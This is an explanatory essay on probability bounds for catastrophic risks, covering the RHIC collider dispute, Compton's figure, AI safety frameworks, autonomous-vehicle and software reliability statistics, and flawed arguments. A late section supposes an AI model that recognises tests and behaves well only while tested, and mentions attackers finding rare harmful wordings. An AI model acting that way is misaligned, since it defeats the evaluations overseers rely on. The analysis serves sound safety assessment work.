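The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared that it might create a "killer strangelet", a speck of hypothetical matter with a negative charge that would pull in nearby nuclei and grow until it consumed the Earth. Physicists had good theoretical reasons to think this impossible. Two groups also looked for evidence that relied less on theory. Cosmic rays have caused similar collisions in space for billions of years, so if these readily made killer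 strangelets, the Moon would be gone and astronomers would see many more exploding stars. The groups used the survival of the Moon and the stars to calculate upper bounds on the probability that RHIC would destroy the Earth in its planned ten years of operation.

Arnon Dar and colleagues gave a main bound of one in 50 million, which they called "safe and stringent". Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied this by the six billion people then alive and got an upper bound of 120 expected deaths. Wit Busza and colleagues, whom Brookhaven had asked to review the danger, gave several bounds that depended on their assumptions. The most conservative, one in 100,000, allows up to 60,000 expected deaths.

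| Bound | Probability over ten years, at most | Expected deaths, at most | Expected loss at $10 million a life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busza, most favourable assumptions | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 | $1.2 million |
| Dar, main bound | 1 in 50 million | 120 | $1.2 billion |
| Dar, if the Earth took up to a billion years to be consumed | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 | $120 billion |
| Busza, most conservative assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 | $600 billion |

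A one in 50 million risk of death can be negligible for each person and still matter when one decision imposes it on everyone. Alvaro de Rujula, a member of Dar's group, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population, and he had a point about individuals. The risk is roughly an American's yearly chance of dying in a shark attack, and at $10 million a life it costs each person 20 cents. By the test of practical safety, anyone with a slight interest in physics could ignore it. But the collider was one decision for six billion people, and the total cost is $1.2 billion. The expected number of deaths is 120, and Kent thought it clear that no government would have authorised RHIC if the experiment had been certain to kill exactly that many people.

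These figures are bounds, not estimates, and he stressed that the true probability is zero if current theory is right. He judges a bound by asking whether we would still go ahead if we knew the probability was exactly that high. If not, the bound isn't enough by itself, though other arguments may justify going ahead.

### Errors that other people could find

In the first version of their report, Busza and colleagues wrote that bounds of about one in 10,000 and one in 50,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent criticised this, they withdrew the phrase, refined their calculations to tighten the bounds tenfold, and wrote that they would not try to decide what limit was acceptable.

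He found other mistakes by checking the arithmetic. According to the same report, Dar's bound was 100 million times lower than the value required for safety. Multiplying one in 50 million by 100 million gives two expected disasters per ten-year run, so the "safe" value would have allowed RHIC to destroy the Earth about once every five years. Dar's group had also written that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, which is 50 million ten-year runs. If each run had a one in 50 million chance of destroying the Earth, the chance that at least one would do so is about 63%.

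In a note added in 2015, Kent guessed at how able physicists had gone wrong. On Busza's first set of figures, if RHIC were almost certain to destroy the Earth, cosmic rays should have made at least 10,000 killer strangelets on the Moon by now. The chance of the Moon surviving them all is e<sup>−10,000</sup>, effectively zero, so its survival is impressive evidence against near-certain disaster. But if RHIC had only a one in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth, the expected number on the Moon would be one, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving. Its survival is therefore very weak evidence against a danger of that size.

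The same reasoning gives the confidence level that Busza's group left out. Each bound is the value at which the Moon had a 37% chance of surviving, so the bound holds with 63% confidence. For 95% confidence, the bounds would have to be three times higher, which would raise the most conservative figure from 60,000 expected deaths to 180,000.

Critics also had reason to look for hidden assumptions in the numerical bounds, since every bound has a derivation. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, points out that the collider uses gold, while the calculations for the Moon relied on collisions involving iron. If only nuclei about as heavy as gold can make killer strangelets, the Moon's survival gives no useful bound. Busza's group had mentioned this in their analysis but neglected it in their conclusions. Dar's bound depended on strangelets made in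 space lasting long enough to end up inside a newly forming star. A strangelet that decayed after an hour would never reach a star, but it might still have time to start destroying the Earth. Kent recommended having one team argue that an experiment is safe and another look for flaws in the argument.

His own figures also needed checking. The published version of his 2003 paper mistakenly doubled Busza's most conservative bound, and he corrected the figure after a reader, Eric Johnson, questioned it.

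The revision of the report does not seem to have led anyone to reconsider the decision to run the collider. As Kent understood it, the American government had authorised RHIC partly on the basis of the first version of Busza's report. He knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to obtain authorisation again after the revision, and in April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the original.

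### Agreeing on a limit first

Kent used British policy on nuclear waste to decide how small the probability bound should be. The country's radiation protection board wanted operators to keep reducing the risk from a disposal site until it was below one in a million a year for the people most exposed, and a typical accident might kill about five of them. Destroying the Earth would kill about 1.2 billion times as many people, so he divided the probability by the same factor and got roughly one in 10<sup>15</sup> a year. He treated this as the highest acceptable bound and thought there was a respectable case for a far lower one, partly because the calculation leaves out future generations, whose value is a separate dispute.

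This calculation is open to challenge, because the board's rule limits the risk to each exposed person, not the expected number of deaths. Dar's bound works out at one in 500 million a year for each person on Earth, 500 times below the board's figure, so the collider passes if judged by individual risk. The same bound is two million times Kent's limit, which is based on expected deaths.

Kent's limit also ignores the benefits of the research, a criticism he accepted as partly fair. Suppose RHIC's discoveries are worth $1 billion (an invented figure). At $10 million a life, the deaths of six billion people would be a loss of $60 quadrillion, so the probability of catastrophe over the ten years would have to be below B/D, or one in 60 million. Dar's main bound is slightly above this threshold, and Busza's most conservative bound is 600 times too high. A collider exactly at Kent's limit would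 have an expected cost of about $600 over the ten years. His limit is therefore much stricter than an ordinary cost-benefit test that counts only people now alive, but most of the published bounds would have failed that test too.

As a third standard, some people at Brookhaven and CERN, the European physics laboratory, suggested that a new danger might be acceptable if it was smaller than the natural risk that an asteroid will wipe out humanity, about one in a billion a year. Dar's bound is twice that risk. Kent had little sympathy for the argument, since an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that many more people die of natural causes.

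These standards differ by a factor of about a million, so scientists who choose one after calculating their bound can easily pick one that the bound meets or nearly meets. Kent proposed that institutions agree on acceptable bounds in advance, research well before any risky experiment whether they can guarantee those bounds, and bring in experts with no stake in the result. Setting criteria in advance is normal practice elsewhere. In the established risk management standards that *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the first stage, before it identifies or analyses particular risks.

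He admitted that strict limits might delay or prevent some interesting experiments. But he thought Brookhaven could almost certainly have obtained much tighter bounds by doing more theoretical work, perhaps combined with cautious trial experiments before the full programme.

### Compton's three in a million

One physicist, Arthur Compton, did claim to have set a limit in advance. During the Second World War, scientists at Los Alamos worried that an atomic bomb might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere or the oceans. Compton had run the bomb project's laboratory in Chicago. In an interview published in 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck reported him as saying that he would have called off the tests if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower.

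About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so Compton's limit of three in a million comes to about 7,000 expected deaths. The war killed several times that many on an average day. People could have used these figures to argue for or against the limit, depending on whether they believed the bomb would shorten the war.

No known calculation could have produced the figure. The study that Los Alamos relied on, by Emil Konopinski and colleagues, used well-established physics to argue that it was unreasonable to expect a runaway reaction. It contained no probability and no results from which anyone could derive one. In 2000, Kent asked Hans Bethe, a leading physicist at Los Alamos, about the figure. Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head", and that it was "far, far too large".

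A made-up number is worse than an honest description of the argument, because readers will compare the number with their own thresholds as though it meant something. A safety claim that includes a number should therefore also show how it was derived. Critics could find the flaws in Busza's bounds because he had shown how he got them, but they could not check Compton's figure because it came without a derivation.

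### The same demand on AI developers

In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark proposed that AI companies calculate the probability that people lose control of a superintelligent AI. He called it the "Compton constant", after Compton's number. This probability would be useful to know, but readers also need to know how much damage losing control could do. It might mean that engineers take a week to shut down a program that has copied itself to other computers, or it might mean human extinction.

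Three researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of disaster from advanced AI, asked for a fuller account in April 2025. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, contrast AI with a bridge, whose collapse can be deadly but will not kill a billion people. The builders of a bridge can state a reasonable upper limit on the damage. The developers of frontier AI talk of outcomes as bad as extinction, so the three think the developers should publish:

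- the total risk they expect to cause
- how reliable their safeguards are
- how often their tests will miss a dangerous capability
- how much residual risk they are willing to accept
- how they arrived at each figure

The total should include causes that nobody has foreseen. Collman and colleagues would accept a rough guess for these, such as a 5% chance of catastrophe from causes the developer has not anticipated. They argue that even a guess to the nearest factor of ten is informative, because people should act very differently on a 20% chance of disaster than on a 0.2% chance.

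Leaving unforeseen causes out of the total risk counts their probability as zero. Suppose a developer adds up the probabilities of every route to catastrophe on its list and gets one in 10,000, but privately thinks there is a one in 100 chance of catastrophe by some other route. The total is then about one in 99, and the listed routes account for only about a hundredth of it. A reader who sees only the one in 10,000 figure will badly underestimate the risk, even if every step of the published analysis is sound.

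A developer might object that critics would attack any number it published. Collman and colleagues reply that inviting such criticism is largely the purpose of publishing one. The collider dispute supports them, since criticism led Busza's group to withdraw a false reassurance and revise their report. Collman and colleagues also say they expect honest figures to show that the risk is unacceptable. A company that disagrees has an incentive to publish a lower figure it can defend, but one that privately agrees has a strong incentive to publish nothing.

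Developers have so far published very little of this kind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. The developers did especially badly on stating how much risk they would accept.

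| What the developer's framework should contain | Best score | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the harm it will not accept | 75% | Meta |
| A limit that combines probability and severity | 10% | Meta, OpenAI, Magic |
| Outside guidance or public input in setting the limit | 10% | Google DeepMind |
| All 65 criteria together | 34% | Anthropic |

A score of 10% means that a framework barely acknowledges the point, so none of the twelve set a real limit on both probability and damage. OpenAI got its 10% for saying how many deaths or how much damage counts as severe, but it didn't say what probability of such harm it would accept. xAI named more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, also without an acceptable probability. Developers are evidently more willing to name a size of harm than a chance of it. That isn't surprising, because saying that it wants to prevent disasters that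 kill thousands doesn't commit a company to ruling anything out.

Stelling and colleagues give two reasons for an explicit limit. Without one, a developer sets its limit implicitly when it chooses its safeguards, and outsiders can't easily examine it. An explicit limit also makes it obvious when a company relaxes its standards. Their scores have weaknesses, though. The researchers judged documents, so a developer with a private numerical limit would get no credit for it. They work for SaferAI, a nonprofit whose own proposals supplied the criteria. They also scored a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026.

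The Future of Life Institute's newer *AI Safety Index* (2026) reached a similar conclusion. Seven experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to June, and the best overall grade was Anthropic's C+. The index found that thresholds in the companies' safety frameworks were "rarely quantitative", a weakness that had persisted since earlier editions. It recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with numerical ones tied to risk. The confirmation is not entirely independent, because the index borrows SaferAI's indicators for this topic and Tegmark co-founded the institute.

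The Future of Life Institute also records how two leading companies define the harms they aim to prevent. Anthropic's definition, in a separate compliance document, includes incidents that kill more than 50 people or cost $1 billion. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is far higher. If both companies announced a one in 10,000 chance of "severe" harm, they would be making quite different claims.

### How far the word "safe" can stretch

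Without numbers, "safe" can describe almost any level of danger. For example, some researchers who expect advanced AI to kill everyone by default call an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match people at most tasks, "safe" if deploying it has at most a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

They set the bar there because they think present methods would make a catastrophe almost certain, so a 50% chance of avoiding a billion deaths would be a great improvement. They also think that anyone who could get the risk of a really useful AGI down to 50% could probably reduce it much further.

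But the definition permits a 50% chance that more than a billion people die. With eight billion people alive, that gives the average person at least a one in 16 chance of death. An AGI could meet the definition and still be over a billion times more dangerous to each person than Orange No. 17, the dye that the FDA could not legally call safe.

At least the definition includes its numbers, so anyone can see what it allows and reject it. Someone told only that experts considered an AGI "safe" could not know that they were using this definition. The billion deaths are a minimum, like the 50 in California's law, so an AGI with a 50% chance of killing everyone would also qualify as safe.

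### A verbal claim rewritten

Suppose a developer announces that the risk of its model helping someone carry out a biological attack is "very low but not negligible", a phrase Anthropic has used. The table shows this statement rewritten as a full claim. The developer and all the figures are invented.

| Part of the claim | The invented model |
|---|---|
| System and conditions of use | One named model, on the developer's own service, with its current filters running |
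| Harm covered | Deaths in biological attacks that would not have happened without the model |
| Size of harm | At most eight billion deaths, because the developer can't justify a lower limit |
| Probability and its unit | Per year, at most 1 in 1,000 for an attack that kills more than 50 people, 1 in 100,000 for more than 10,000, and 1 in 100 million for more than ten million |
| Unforeseen causes | Included, and responsible for half of each figure |
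| Confidence | 90% that all three bounds hold |
| Evidence | Trials of how much the model helps novices, attempts to defeat the filters, records of past attacks, an outside review |
| Baseline | The same year without this model, but with its competitors still available |
| Judge | A national regulator |
| Decision served | Whether the model may stay on sale for the next 12 months |

The claim needs several probabilities because a single pair of bounds would be almost useless here. If the developer said only that the annual chance of an attack killing more than 50 people was at most one in 1,000, and that no attack could kill more than eight billion, the product would be eight million expected deaths a year. That upper bound is valid, but it counts every such attack as killing everyone.

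With three probabilities, the regulator can take the worst case within each range and add up the results.

| Deaths in the attack | Probability per year, at most | Worst case in the range | Expected deaths, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 to 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 10,001 to ten million | 1 in 100,000 | Ten million | 100 |
| More than ten million | 1 in 100 million | Eight billion | 80 |
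| Total | | | 190 |

At $10 million a life, 190 deaths come to $1.9 billion. These bounds are enough to justify another year of sales if the regulator thinks it is worth $5 billion more than the next best option, but not if she thinks it is worth only $1 billion more. In that case, she can ask for better evidence about attacks in the middle range, which would help most because more than half of the total comes from that range. Some of the evidence she would want does not exist for real models. The Future of Life Institute reports that none of the nine companies had run controlled trials of how much its flagship model helps people to cause harm.

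She can also check part of the claim against events. If 100 models each carried the same claim and the risks were independent, the chance of two or more attacks in one year that each killed over 50 people would be below one in 200. Two such attacks would be a good reason to stop believing the claims. She could not realistically wait long enough to test the bound of one in 100 million this way, so she has to judge it by the argument behind it.

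The 90% confidence also matters because it leaves a 10% chance that a bound is wrong. If the expected toll in that case were 10,000 deaths a year, this would add 1,000 expected deaths a year to the 190.

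## How small a probability the evidence can support

The regulator could never wait long enough to check the rewritten claim's bound of one in 100 million against events, so she had to judge it by the argument behind it. A short calculation shows how long one would have to wait to check any bound. It also explains much of the disagreement between people who want developers to state probabilities and people who think most such figures are guesses.

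Suppose a machine fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a record that clean would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

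p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives the 1.5% bound for 200 released models that have caused no catastrophe. With only five models, it gives 60%, while the exact answer is 45%. The approximation is close enough for about 30 or more trials. The 3 is for 95% confidence. For 63% confidence, the level of the collider bounds, the number is 1, and for 99% it is 4.6.

For a rate per hour, n is the number of hours. Supporting a bound of one failure in a billion hours, the figure in aviation guidance, would require three billion hours without a failure. A single machine would take about 342,000 years to run that long. A fleet of 1,000 airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year would take 1,000 years. If that fleet had no failures in its 30-year life, the record would support a bound of only one failure in 30 million hours.

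The hypothetical shuttle operator has the same problem. To support its claim of at most one pedestrian strike in ten million hours, it would need 30 million operating hours without a strike, which would take a hundred shuttles 75 years. But the commuter who values her ride at $10 doesn't need a figure that low. Her threshold for a fatal crash is one in a million per ride, and with two million rides a year, the operator could support that bound after 18 months without a death. Supporting the operator's own figure of one in a hundred million per ride would take 150 years without a death.

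### Miles on the road

Automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated this distance in *Driving to safety* from the death rate on American roads, about 1.09 per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports the same figure. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

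Estimating the death rate takes much longer than bounding it. The percentage error in a count shrinks only with the square root of the count, so an estimate accurate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths. If the cars were as dangerous as human drivers, they would cause that many deaths in about 8.8 billion miles, which the same hundred cars would take 400 years to drive. Kalra and Paddock concluded that it would be impossible for developers to demonstrate their cars' safety by test-driving alone before releasing them.

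Fortune (2016) quoted Paddock as saying that even 10 million autonomous miles would not be enough to draw statistical conclusions about safety, at a time when no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million. She was right about deaths but too pessimistic about more common crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises a study by Kusano and colleagues that compared 7.1 million miles by Waymo's driverless taxis with human benchmarks and found 80% fewer crashes with any reported injury. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for the general driving population. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) adds that the reduction was 90% compared with recent cars that have modern driver assistance.

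Waymo's figures for five areas add up to about 271 million miles driven without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than average human drivers would have had, a 95% reduction, which implies about three such crashes instead of 58. A count of three is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true average of up to 7.75, so if the human benchmark is right, the reduction is at least 87%.

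The evidence on deaths alone is much weaker, because at the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths in that distance. Waymo's comparison counts deaths together with serious injuries, so the table shows the bound for several possible numbers of fatal crashes.

| Fatal crashes in 271 million miles | 95% upper bound per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 |
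| 1 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2.3 |

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American road fatality rate at between 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. If the self-driving taxis had no fatal crashes, their record would just about support the claim that they are no deadlier than human drivers. A single fatal crash would leave the record too weak to support that claim, although the taxis could still be far safer than human drivers.

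Any bound on the death rate also assumes that future miles will resemble past ones. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that Waymo's taxis drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. The software also changes. If Waymo replaced it with a very different system, only the miles driven since then would clearly count, and 50 million of them without a death would support an upper bound of six deaths per 100 million miles.

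### Software and the billion-hour target

Aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours excludes software faults, according to Littlewood and Strigini (1993) in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. The industry's 1985 software standard explained that methods for estimating the probability of such errors did not give trustworthy enough results, so it prescribed good practice and documentation instead. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* records that the 2011 edition kept a similar warning about predicting reliability from the way developers wrote the software.

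Software fails when an input triggers a flaw that has been there from the first day, not because it wears out. Nobody can predict when that input will arrive, so it still makes sense to speak of a failure rate. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper from the same year, calculated how long testers would have to wait to see one failure of a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The average wait would be 1,141,550 years with a single copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

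Developers can also fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program failed on 98% of its inputs at first, and on fewer than one in 1,000 after a few repairs. If the trend had continued, the programmers would have reached the flight target after removing 23 faults. But rarer inputs trigger the faults that appear later, and finding the last of the 23 would have taken about 340,000 years of testing. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

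They also worked out what a clean record should lead an observer to believe. If she starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and watches it run for t<sub>0</sub> hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

t<sub>0</sub> / (t<sub>0</sub> + t).

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours and about a one in a million chance of another billion. An assessor can reach a more optimistic conclusion only by starting with good reasons for optimism. For example, to conclude from the same test that there is an even chance of another million failure-free hours, the assessor must already believe this before the test begins.

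These limits vary with the system. Butler and Finelli calculated that testers could verify the flight target in about 16 months if the program received only one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, but a flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one useful case, and that where they can, they may miss chances to reduce risk if they merely follow a standard.

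Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their argument after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and objected to readers who had taken it to set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. Faster computers had made far longer simulated tests possible, so doubts about whether the test equipment could recognise a wrong answer mattered more. Requirements had also become stricter, from no more than one failure in ten million demands for the protection system of a British reactor planned 20 years earlier to no more than one in a billion for that of a newly proposed reactor.

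### What argument adds to testing

Engineers who can't test a whole system for long enough can test its parts and reason about how they combine. For three safety valves in one factory hall, 3,000 clean trials of each valve would support a failure probability of at most one in 1,000 per valve. If the valves fail independently, the chance that all three fail together is then at most one in a billion. Supporting that bound by testing the three valves together would take three billion clean trials instead of 9,000. Testing them separately gives a little less confidence, because all three individual bounds have to hold.

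Software engineers have tried the same approach by having three teams write the same program separately and using the majority result. Butler and Finelli give an example in which each version fails once in a million runs and the computer runs them every second. If the versions fail independently, two of them will fail together about once in 100 million hours. Without that assumption, the same test results are consistent with a rate as high as one failure in 100 hours.

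John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently by giving a million inputs to 27 versions of one program. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everybody, so separate teams make mistakes in the same places. Testers could in principle show that particular versions do fail independently, but this would take just as long as testing the whole system, because joint failures would have to be as rare as failures of the whole system. If joint failures happened once in ten million hours, testers could run the versions for 100 years and still have a 92% chance of seeing none.

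Arguments from safety margins have similar limits. An engineer who builds a bridge to carry three times its expected load can be confident that it will carry a normal one, because steel that holds a heavy lorry will hold a light one. The same reasoning doesn't work for software, because a program that handles one number correctly may still crash on the next.

A company's good record helps a little. If all ten of its previous systems met their targets and we knew nothing else, Littlewood and Strigini's formula would give the next one a 1 in 12 chance of falling short. Mathematical proof can provide much stronger evidence, but people make mistakes in proofs, and a proof applies to a description of the system and its surroundings, which may be wrong.

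One solution is to require less reliability from each part. Littlewood and Strigini report that British nuclear guidelines did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. A designer who needed a lower figure for the plant had to add a separate safety mechanism.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

An expert who calculates the probability of a disaster does so on the assumption that the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how much that assumption matters when the answer is very small. Let X be the disaster, A the event that the argument is sound and ¬A the event that it is flawed. Then

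P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|¬A)P(¬A).

In their example, the argument gives a probability of 10<sup>−9</sup>, or one in a billion. The reader thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and that the disaster would still have only a one in 1,000 chance if it were. The total is

10<sup>−9</sup> × 0.999 + 10<sup>−3</sup> × 10<sup>−3</sup> ≈ 10<sup>−6</sup>.

The resulting probability is one in a million, a thousand times the published figure. Almost all of it comes from the chance of a flaw, so refining the calculation from one in a billion to one in a trillion would hardly change what the reader should believe.

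One in 1,000 is probably too low an estimate of the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 medical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Journals retract papers only for errors that somebody notices. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained mistakes, mostly in rounding or copying. Hospital staff get 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though a patient's life may depend on the arithmetic. A correct calculation can also rest on a bad model or a mistaken theory.

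When an argument gives a probability of one in a billion, doubt about the argument will usually raise the probability, because almost any other figure the reader might fall back on is higher. Doubt about an estimate such as 40% could as easily lower it as raise it.

P(X|¬A) is the weaker point because the reader has to choose its value without help from the argument. If she has other grounds for putting it at one in a million, as she may well have for a disaster that would need several unlikely things to happen at once, the total is only two in a billion. But she can't leave the term out. No single argument can support Kent's limit for collider experiments, roughly one in 10<sup>15</sup> a year, unless the disaster would be almost as unlikely if the argument failed.

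A second argument can greatly reduce the total probability of disaster. If two arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the chance of disaster when both are flawed is still one in 1,000, the total drops to about two in a billion. But two arguments that rely on the same physics can fail together, as the valves can. Even a one in 10,000 chance of a shared flaw would raise the total to about one in ten million.

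Written safety cases for AI have so far not come close to such low chances of a flaw. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines part of an argument that a model cannot help with serious cyberattacks. That part has seven components, all of which must hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a reader has to be about 99.3% confident in each component, since 0.993<sup>7</sup> is about 0.95. A reader who is only 95% confident in each component can be only about 70% confident in the conclusion.

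Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers can reach 99.3% where a component depends on a judgement about the future. A complete safety case would have many more components, although several different arguments for the same component would give it stronger support. Barrett and colleagues also tried using language models as a panel of experts to estimate the probabilities. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce and examine but doesn't ensure that they are accurate.

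Even 95% confidence in a safety argument may not be enough to support a very small probability of catastrophe. If the argument puts the chance at one in a million, a reader who thinks it has a 5% chance of being wrong, and who would put the chance of catastrophe at one in 100 if it were, should estimate the total chance at about one in 2,000.

### Stated numbers and what happened

NASA's space shuttle is a rare case where two stated probabilities of failure can be compared with the outcome, which was two shuttles lost in 135 flights. If the engineers' figure of one in 100 per flight was right, the chance of losing at least two was about 39%. If the managers' figure of one in 100,000 was right, that chance was about one in a million.

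A simple method was enough for the engineers. Feynman's appendix to the accident report describes an estimate based on nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, of which 121 had failed, or about one in 24. With special care, he wrote, builders might get the failure rate below one in 100, but probably not to one in 1,000. Even the engineers may have been too optimistic at first, since NASA's later analysis put the risk at around one in ten on the early flights and about one in 90 on the last ones. To justify their number, the managers needed a reason to think the shuttle was 4,000 times more reliable than its predecessors, and they had none.

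The record of nuclear reactors is harder to interpret. The American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 put the probability of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. There had been too few accidents to estimate this directly, so the study traced how equipment and operators could fail and combined the probabilities of those failures. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The group could not tell whether the figures were too high or too low. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later, about half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

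By then, American power reactors had run for about 500 reactor-years. At one in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a meltdown was about 2.5%, so the accident was evidence against the figure but did not refute it. Major accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima have since brought the worldwide total to three in roughly 20,000 reactor-years. At the study's rate, the expected number would be one, and the chance of three or more would be about 8%. Chernobyl's design was also very different from those of the two American plants the analysts had studied. The record suggests that the estimate was too low for the world's reactors, perhaps by a factor of three, but half a century of operation is too little to be sure.

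Fukushima shows more clearly how such a calculation can go wrong. Three reactor cores melted there within days. If each core's chance of melting that year had been one in 20,000, independent of the others, the chance of all three melting would have been about one in eight trillion. But the meltdowns were not independent, because a single tsunami had disabled the power supplies of all three reactors.

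### Estimates for AI

Researchers have begun to estimate the probability of some dangers from AI, mostly by asking experts. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 experienced forecasters. The median specialist put the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3% a year, and at 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Individual answers varied widely.

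Most of the specialists expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but the institute reported that an OpenAI model had already reached it by spring 2025. People who are wrong by five years or more about when AI will gain a capability may also overestimate or underestimate the harm.

The historical record is too short to show which of the two probabilities is closer to the truth. If no such epidemic has happened in the 80 years since the Second World War, the upper bound is about 3.7% a year, which is consistent with both. Even the number of such epidemics is uncertain, because scientists dispute the origins of the 1977 influenza and of Covid-19. Ruling out 1.5% would take another 120 years without such an epidemic, and by then the technology would have changed completely.

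The survey is still useful for some decisions. The specialists thought that screening orders for synthetic DNA, together with safeguards on the models, would bring the risk most of the way back to 0.3%. A reduction of one percentage point would avert at least 1,000 expected deaths a year, which is worth $10 billion if each life is valued at $10 million. If the specialists overstated the danger tenfold, the measures would still be worth $1 billion a year.

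SaferAI, the nonprofit whose researchers scored developers' safety frameworks, has tried a more detailed method for cyberattacks. In December 2025 it published nine risk models, each of which breaks a type of attack into steps. Human experts, and language models acting as experts, estimated how a model's scores on hacking tests would affect four quantities:

number of attackers × attacks by each × chance of success × damage per attack.

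The researchers then drew thousands of random values from each range of estimates and multiplied them to get a spread of possible losses. They found that AI made attacks more effective across the models, though in different ways.

A risk estimate made by multiplying four expert estimates has a wide margin of error but can still be useful. If each of the four could be three times higher or lower, and the errors are independent, the product could typically be about nine times higher or lower. If all the experts are too optimistic in the same way, it could be wrong by a factor of 81. Cyberattacks happen often enough for researchers to compare the models with police reports and insurance claims, but nobody can do this for an engineered pandemic.

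### Models that recognise tests and people who adapt

The rule of three assumes that the trials resemble the use that follows. For a valve, testers can mostly ensure this by choosing realistic conditions. Bengio worries that an AI model might detect a test and behave well until it ends.

Suppose a model recognises a share r of its tests and always behaves well in those. Only the others reveal anything, so n clean tests support a bound of

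3 / ((1 − r)n).

With 30,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the probability of failure is one in 10,000 if the model recognises none of them as tests, one in 1,000 if it recognises 90%, and one in 100 if it recognises 99%. If it recognises all of them, the tests give no bound. The developer doesn't know what share the model recognises, and running more tests of the same kind won't reveal it. Tests that the model can't distinguish from real use, or direct evidence about its internal workings, would help more than a larger number of tests it can recognise.

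Simulated tests can mislead even when the system cannot detect that it is being tested. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) defines residual risk as the average failure rate over all the situations a system will meet, weighted by how often it meets them. If a simulator includes difficult situations less often than the system will meet them in use, the measured failure rate will be too low, and running more tests will not correct it.

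People also change their behavior once a system is in use. Pedestrians who learn that the shuttle always stops for them may step out in front of it more often. If they did so ten times as often, the chance of a strike would rise from one in ten million to one in a million per hour, even with the brakes working as well as before.

Attackers are a harder case because they look for failures on purpose. A chatbot might give a dangerous answer to only one wording in a million, and a test with 30,000 ordinary questions would almost certainly miss it. Once somebody finds that wording and posts it online, it could work nearly every time. To account for this, He et al. would assess the system under the worst conditions one could reasonably expect. This gives a more cautious figure, but somebody has to decide which attacks are reasonable to expect.

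### What a loose bound can settle

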